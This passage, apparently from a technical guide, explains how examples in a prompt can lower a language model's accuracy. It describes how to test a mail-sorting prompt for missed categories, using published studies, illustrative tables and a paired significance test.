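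Models can copy methods as well as answers from examples. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. For each test question, a search program found the most similar problems in a large collection and added them to the prompt with full solutions. One question was about choosing chairs so that no chosen chair has two chosen neighbors. The example had a rule against adjacent pairs, and the model wrongly applied that stricter rule to the chairs.

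On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, adding one example to the prompt lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and adding three lowered it by up to 35%. Missing coverage probably doesn't explain the drop, because the program had picked the examples for their similarity to the question.

Wang and colleagues then let the model reason with the example in view but removed it before the model wrote its answer. Accuracy improved but stayed below that of a prompt with no examples, so copying at the last step explains only part of the loss. In a fuller version of the method, the model compares the example problem with the new one, notes which techniques carry over, and then solves the new problem without seeing the example's solution. This raised GPT-4.1's score on the competition from 34% without examples to 48%, so the examples did contain useful information.

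### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

Some models do best with no examples. In the news-sorting study by Dwivedi and Soni, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout both did. Llama 3.1 8B improved with one example but lost most of that gain with eight. Its macro-F1 was 0.525 with no examples, 0.865 with one and 0.553 with eight.

As with Llama 4 Scout, a missing topic can't explain the low score at eight examples. Dwivedi and Soni suggest the longer prompt overwhelmed the model, but that seems doubtful. Eight short news items are little text for a model built to read very long documents, and eight examples helped the same model in Krishna Kumar's tests. The examples were also ordered by topic, so recency could have favored the last one.

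Dwivedi and Soni attribute the collapse to malformed answers, but they don't report how many there were. A program has to find the label in whatever the model writes. If it finds none, it counts the answer as wrong, even when a person could read it easily. Malformed answers require a better program or a clearer instruction about format, while wrong topics may require different examples.

For Llama 3.3 70B, they do separate unreadable answers from classification errors. With five examples, their first program could not read 76% of the answers, and macro-F1 was 0.256. A second program, which searched for the category names more flexibly, failed on only 2%, and macro-F1 rose to 0.785. With two examples, the second program found a label in every answer, yet macro-F1 was at its lowest, far below the score without examples. They conclude that the remaining loss comes from real classification errors.

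There are reasons to doubt that conclusion. The second program takes the first category name it finds, so it would read "This story about world markets belongs under Business" as "World". It could therefore find a label in every answer and still get some of them wrong. They also say that the first program missed labels inside full sentences, but the published code accepts a label anywhere in the answer. The sample answer they quote is also longer than the study's limit of 20 tokens. Reading a few dozen of the raw answers would show how many were really wrong.

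Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, show how much a model's score can depend on the way its answers are read. They gave Qwen2.5-7B one worked example from a set of school mathematics problems, in which each solution ends with four hash signs and the answer. The model scored 3.0% when a program looked for a number in that format and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked the model for only its final answer. It had solved most of the problems but hadn't adopted the format from a single example. With 16 examples, the two scores were 81.1% and 84.5%.

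Examples still did some real harm in that study. Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, scored 83.8% with no examples and at most 74.2% with solutions from the dataset. It scored 83.3% with eight solutions it had written itself to problems from the same dataset. Both sets of examples showed the same sort of problem, so most of the loss must come from the way the dataset's solutions were written. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating an unfamiliar style distracts the model from the mathematics.

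Correctly labeled examples can also lower accuracy because of their inputs. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* describes prompts with 32 labeled sentences from film reviews. The researchers negated some of the sentences, for example changing "I can say that this film is wonderful" to "I can't say that this film is wonderful", and updated the labels. Every example was still correct, but accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the score without examples. Such a prompt has too many examples of an unusual kind, so removing them should help, though removing examples wouldn't fill a coverage gap.

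### Reasoning models

Reasoning models may be especially prone to harm from examples, because they already produce their own worked solutions. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for older models such as o3 and o4-mini, advises developers to try a prompt without examples first and to make sure that any they add closely match the instructions. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that for strong models, examples chosen by a search program mostly did no better than a zero-shot prompt and mainly helped with the format of the answer. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in altered versions of everyday situations, DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% without examples and between 88% and 98% with them.

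Models may imitate the length of the examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer worked solutions generally improved base models' scores on one set of mathematics problems. But on harder problems, examples can keep a model from reasoning for as long as it needs, so the developers left them out.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, found the opposite in most of their tests. They used models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Five worked examples raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 10% to 43.3%. The examples also reduced the average number of times it interrupted itself to recheck its work from 414 per question to fewer than three.

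The scores without examples are suspiciously low, though. The 7-billion-parameter model solved only 36% of a set of grade-school problems, and many answers contained almost no reasoning. Perhaps the examples mostly made up for a poor set-up. The model that did best on the competition without examples fell from 36.7% to 23.3% with them, but that is only four questions out of 30. Ge and colleagues also found that one example worked better than several.

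Nearly all of this evidence comes from math problems and similar puzzles, which have no fixed list of labels. So it doesn't show whether a reasoning model that sorts mail needs an example of every category. A shop that uses such a model should at least compare its prompt with a version that has no examples.

### Telling the faults apart

A prompt can have several of these faults at once, so it is best to change one thing at a time and compare each category's recall and precision before and after.

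| Fault | Symptom | Change to the prompt that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | One kind of input has low recall, whatever the order of the examples | Add examples of that kind, then withhold them again |
| Majority-label bias | The most frequent label in the examples comes up too often | Give every label the same number of examples |
| Recency bias | The last label in the prompt comes up too often | Reorder the same examples |
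| Shifted strictness | Misses fall and false alarms rise, or the reverse, across many kinds of input | Replace borderline examples with clear ones on the same topics |
| Copied answers | Wrong answers match an example's answer | Replace that example with one that has a different answer |
| Unsuitable style or length | Results are worse than without examples, even on the kinds shown | Remove all the examples, or use solutions the model wrote itself |
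| Unreadable answers | The score is low, but a person can find the right answer in the text | Ask for the label alone, and read a sample of the raw answers |

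## How to test a prompt for missed categories

The shop's staff can test the prompt for missed categories with a set of labeled messages and a few versions of the prompt. The shop's results below are invented.

### Withholding one label at a time

Suppose the shop now uses six labels. Billing, login and delivery are common, while privacy, press inquiries and job applications are rare and together make up 5% of the mail. The staff compare three prompts with the same instructions, which list all six labels:

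| Prompt | Examples |
|---|---|
| No examples | none |
| Full coverage | five of each label, 30 in total |
| One rare label withheld | six of each of the other five labels, 30 in total |

The staff keep the total at 30 examples so that a drop in the score can't come from having fewer of them. They withhold privacy, press inquiries and job applications in turn, because a low score on privacy alone could be peculiar to that category. Liu's four-way test also kept the number of examples fixed and used ten draws, but it withheld only "dog".

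The results also depend on which examples are in the prompt and in what order. The staff should repeat the comparison with perhaps five random sets of examples, shuffling each set once and then using it for every test message. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes a test of this kind that used the same ten sets of examples for every question in a task.

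Each rare label needs about 100 test messages. If job applications make up 1% of the mail, finding 100 of them means reading about 10,000 messages, so it's easier to get them from the team that handled past applications. A keyword search is quick, but it finds the applications with the most obvious wording, which the model probably gets right anyway. The test set doesn't have to match the proportions in the mail, because recall is calculated separately for each category.

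No test message should closely resemble an example in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested their moderation filter on harmful texts with some words altered. It blocked about 85% of the most heavily altered negative texts when the prompt contained nothing related to them, and over 99% when the prompt contained the original and one altered copy. Near-copies of the examples could likewise raise the shop's test results and hide a category the prompt misses.

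If the live prompt uses examples chosen for their similarity to the input, the test prompt should too. Long and colleagues found that performance fell when all the examples came from classes other than the correct one, and fell further when those examples resembled the input.

Withholding a label may also make no difference because the prompt rarely showed it anyway. In *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (2023), removing the "neutral" class from the example pool did no harm. But even with the full pool, "neutral" was among the three most common classes in the retrieved examples for only 9% of the neutral test items.

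Some researchers choose examples separately for each test item and leave out any that have its correct label. Cho and colleagues did this, and *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* (2025) did it in one test with four examples per question. This method measures recall on withheld labels, but it can't measure how the same prompt performs on the labels it includes, because each prompt is tested only on an item whose label is missing.

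### Reading the results

Averaged over the three rounds, the shop's results might look like this:

| Prompt | Recall on the three common labels | Recall on the withheld label |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 80% | 78% |
| Full coverage | 89% | 85% |
| One rare label withheld | 90% | 60% |

The last column shows recall on the same messages throughout, including under the prompts that don't withhold their label.

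Compared with no examples, the incomplete set raises recall on the common labels by 10 points and lowers it on the withheld label by 18. The change on the withheld label relative to the common ones is −18 − 10 = −28 points. This figure should be reported with the two separate changes, because it would also be −28 if recall rose by 28 points on the common labels and stayed the same on the withheld label, which would do no harm.

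The drop from full coverage, 25 points here, measures the effect of leaving examples out. If recall on the withheld label had been 81%, the incomplete examples would have been better than none, but adding the missing ones would still have helped.

Without a zero-shot prompt for comparison, a poor prompt can look good. Dikaios and colleagues compared prompts that each had one example, varying the example's label. An example in which one sentence followed from another generally brought the model's mix of labels closest to the true mix. But on MNLI, two of the five models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, came closer with no examples.

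Now suppose the shop adopts a prompt with no examples of any rare label, and that this does about as much harm as withholding them one at a time. Overall accuracy changes as follows:

```
no examples:          0.95 × 80%  +  0.05 × 78%  =  79.9%
incomplete examples:  0.95 × 90%  +  0.05 × 60%  =  88.5%
```

In 1,000 messages, the shop gains 95 correct answers on common topics and loses nine on rare ones.

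### A paired test

An 18-point drop could be chance if the test is small. The staff have 300 messages with rare labels, 100 for each, and every message goes through both the zero-shot prompt and the prompt that withholds its label. They can therefore count how many answers changed:

| | Right with the label withheld | Wrong with the label withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Right with no examples | 162 | 72 |
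| Wrong with no examples | 18 | 48 |

Only the 72 newly wrong and 18 newly right answers affect the difference:

```
change          =  (18 − 72) / 300  =  −18 points

standard error  =  √( 18 + 72 − (18 − 72)² / 300 ) / 300  ≈  3.0 points

95% interval    =  −18 ± 1.96 × 3.0  ≈  −24 to −12 points
```

The drop is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. If the staff had tested each prompt on a different set of 300 messages, the interval would have been about 7 points either way instead of 6. For a single label with 100 messages and the same proportions, it would be about 10 points either way. With 30 messages it would be over 18, too wide to rule out the possibility that nothing changed.

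Running five draws of examples on the same 300 messages doesn't give 1,500 independent results. The simplest solution is to average each message's results over the draws before comparing the prompts. To make the interval also reflect the variation between draws, the staff can resample. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, did something similar with ten versions of a prompt. They repeatedly drew a random selection of versions, then of documents within each version, and recalculated the difference each time.

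It also helps to check which labels the missed messages received. In a four-way test by Zhang and colleagues, the model labeled misclassified harmful texts "benign" more often than it gave them another harmful label. For a moderation system, labeling a harmful text "benign" is the more serious error, and a recall figure doesn't distinguish the two errors.

### Finding out what the model lacks

If recall on a withheld label is low, changing the prompt one piece at a time can help to find the cause.

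One such change is to name the label. The shop's test prompts list every label, but many real prompts don't, including the original inbox prompt. Running the withheld prompt with and without the name shows how much the name contributes. In Long and colleagues' experiment, examples from the wrong classes made the model less accurate at choosing among the permitted labels, and they did less to bring its answers into the permitted set. Naming the label should mainly help bring answers into that set.

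Naming a category can make a model apply it too readily, so the staff should also check precision. *Pristine Models* (2026) describes this problem in a model that judged images. The model answered yes too often when asked about one category at a time, so the researchers presented all the categories together.

The staff can also add a definition. To isolate its effect, they should change nothing else. The prompts in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, for example, differ only in how they describe the document types. If the shop's own definition restores recall but a dictionary definition doesn't, the model was probably applying the word's ordinary meaning rather than the shop's.

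If the shop's definition doesn't help, that could still be the cause, because models don't always follow definitions. Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions among the labels in three collections of political texts, so the definition of a march might appear under "rally". On average, Mistral 7B followed the new definitions for only 3% to 13% of the texts and kept the original labels for 21% to 56%. Filing deletion requests under "login" also conflicts with the label's usual meaning, though less severely. The models followed the swapped definitions much more often when given examples relabeled to match, so the shop should probably add a deletion request labeled "login" along with the definition.

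An "other" label won't restore recall on privacy requests, but it may move them out of the login queue and into one that a person reads. *Depth and Autonomy* (2025) shows how much an explicit way to decline can matter. A model asked to list pieces of evidence made up about five to seven on average when it had no such option, but listed none in 99 of 100 runs when it did. After adding the label, the staff should check whether messages that belong under the common labels are ending up in "other".

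Prompt writers should also repeat this check whenever they change models. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that adding "all of the above" to multiple-choice questions hardly changed how models compared with each other (a correlation of 0.99 with their original scores). The correlation was 0.87 with "none of the above", but that was a bigger change to the test because it replaced the correct answer.

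Contextual calibration may restore only some of the lost recall. When Liu tried it on the dog and cat task, a 40-point gap remained between one-sided and balanced examples.

Including examples of every category doesn't always work best. Mishra and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B sort sentences from party platforms into 49 categories. Its weighted F1 was 0.527 with two examples of every category and 0.570 with only the eight most similar examples, which can't cover more than eight categories. But weighted F1 counts each category in proportion to its size, so it could easily hide a gain on the rare ones.

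### Saying that the examples are not exhaustive

The easiest change is to add a sentence such as "These examples are not exhaustive, and other kinds of message will occur." A prompt in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) uses similar wording to request significant issues "including but not limited to" eight kinds, but the paper doesn't isolate the effect of that phrase. There seems to be no controlled experiment on whether such a sentence makes a model find categories that its examples leave out.

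The closest evidence comes from other tasks. OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026) warns that its voice model can overuse sample phrases, and suggests telling it to vary its responses. In the guide's demonstration, the model then stopped repeating "Got it", but the guide gives no measurements. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that telling models to "think outside the box" made their ideas moderately but consistently more novel, though they still converged on familiar solutions. Both cases concern variety in what a model writes, and a model can vary its phrasing without getting better at recognizing a deletion request.

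The forum post *Don't fight your LLM, redirect it* gives less reason to expect that rewording a prompt will help. It describes a model that was asked to list the API definitions in each file of a codebase and kept listing some for files that had none. Many explicit rewordings failed, and the post recommends giving the model an easy way to report the problem instead. This is only one person's experience.

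The sentence probably helps less than naming the missing label. It makes clear that the model can use labels the examples don't show, but it doesn't supply the missing one. If the instructions already list "privacy", the sentence may add little. Otherwise, the model might answer "data deletion", which a person would understand but a program that accepts only six labels would reject.

The staff can find out by adding the sentence to the withheld prompt and rerunning the same 300 messages. They should also try a neutral sentence of similar length, because any added line changes the prompt's format as well as its content. *Sample What You Say* (2026) acknowledges this problem in a test that removed the sentence listing the valid answers.

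### A published comparison with 0, 3 and 10 examples

Many studies compare prompts with and without examples but don't withhold a category on purpose. A recent benchmark shows why it is risky to assume that the categories models miss in these studies were left out of the examples.

*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested six models on finding nine kinds of passage that can bias a reader. In Illusory Truth, for example, a claim gains credibility through repetition, and in Authority Bias, an expert's title takes the place of evidence. The test set was 50 news articles that two people annotated and a third reviewed. The prompts contained 0, 3 or 10 other annotated articles, chosen in three random draws.

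The F1 scores below combine the decisions on all articles and biases. The last two columns give the share of articles where the model identified exactly the right set of biases.

| Model | F1: no examples | F1: 3 examples | F1: 10 examples | Full set right: no examples | Full set right: 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.543 | 0.637 | 0.679 | 4% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.590 | 0.614 | 0.643 | 3% | 9% |
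| Grok 4.5 | 0.625 | 0.653 | 0.680 | 2% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.448 | 0.543 | 0.654 | 0% | 5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.685 | 7% | 13% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.582 | 0.613 | 0.636 | 0% | 5% |

Every model's F1 rose. In paired tests over the articles, the gain from ten examples was statistically significant for four of the six models, and the gain from three examples was significant for only two. None of the models' gains in matching the full set was significant. When Fettach and De Bie scored one annotator against the other, F1 was 0.745 and the full set matched in 36% of articles.

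The low rate of full sets isn't by itself evidence of missing examples, because a full set requires nine correct decisions about the same article. A model that got each decision right 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get all nine right in only about 13% of articles (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13).

Results for each bias are available only for the prompt with ten examples. Averaged over the models, F1 ranged from 0.89 for Illusory Truth, which occurs in 45 of the 50 articles, to 0.34 for the Bandwagon Effect (appeals to popularity), which occurs in seven. Without matching zero-shot scores, we can't tell from these figures for which biases the examples raised or lowered F1.

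Fettach and De Bie don't report which biases each prompt's examples covered, but their sampling method allows a rough estimate. Declinism, which presents the past as better than the present, occurs in six articles. When a model reads one of them, only five of the other 49 articles can provide an example. Treating the draw as fully random gives these chances that the prompt has none:

| Bias | Articles with the bias | No example among 3 | No example among 10 |
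|---|---|---|---|
| Declinism | 6 | 72% | 30% |
| Bandwagon Effect | 7 | 67% | 23% |
| Hindsight Bias | 11 | 50% | 8% |

Many prompts therefore happened to contain no example of a rare bias. But missing examples alone don't explain the errors. A model should use a missing category too rarely, yet with ten examples the models found Declinism in an average of 10.5 articles instead of six. They found Hindsight Bias, which presents past events as having been predictable, in 7.5 articles instead of 11, although their prompts included more examples of it than of Declinism. Fettach and De Bie attribute the errors to models reacting to surface cues, such as any mention of the past. Every prompt also named and briefly defined all nine biases, so the examples were never a model's only source of information about them.

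One result looks like a coverage gap. With three examples, Grok 4.5's combined F1 rose from 0.625 to 0.653, but its macro-F1 fell from 0.560 to 0.543, which suggests worse results on the rarer biases. This happened with only one of the six models, and the fall is small enough to be chance. The existing data may allow a better check. The draws come from fixed seeds and the evaluation code is public, so anyone with access to the articles should be able to identify which prompts lacked a Declinism example and compare recall with and without one.

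### Looking for categories nobody has named

Rotating the withheld label tests only labels somebody has already thought of. To find others, the staff have to read real messages. They should sample randomly from all the mail, not just the "other" queue, because a deletion request that the model files under "login" never reaches that queue. If a kind of message makes up 1% of the mail, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

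Two people should sort the sample separately, without looking at the prompt's labels. For each message, they can note what the customer wants and what the shop must do, then group similar notes. Noting what the shop must do can reveal a missing criterion, such as the flag for deletion requests.

They should compare their groups with the prompt only after that. If a group belongs under an existing label but resembles none of that label's examples, the prompt needs an example of it. A group with no label needs either a new label or a clear place under "other".

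Starting from a list can narrow what people notice. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts who received a model's list of 22 topics mostly merged or removed topics, added few of their own, and ended up with 12. Other experts sorted the same documents without the list. Only five of the 20 topics in the combined final list came up in both settings, though some of that difference may be due to different people doing the sorting.

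Models can help with a first pass if their prompt doesn't contain the list either. For *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), researchers asked three models to describe the errors in 3,000 pieces of reasoning about software vulnerabilities. The models didn't see the researchers' own eight categories and came up with 324 different labels, which the researchers then mapped to the eight. Almost anything fits a broad enough category, so whoever does this mapping for the shop should be free to answer "none of these". Using more than one model also makes sense. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) describes a way to compare the categories that different companies' models generate from the same texts, including how much of the material each set covers.

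A Good–Turing estimate can help the staff decide whether to keep reading. Once they have collected 30 messages of a new kind, they can run the withheld test on that kind, but with so few messages only a severe drop in recall will be distinguishable from chance.
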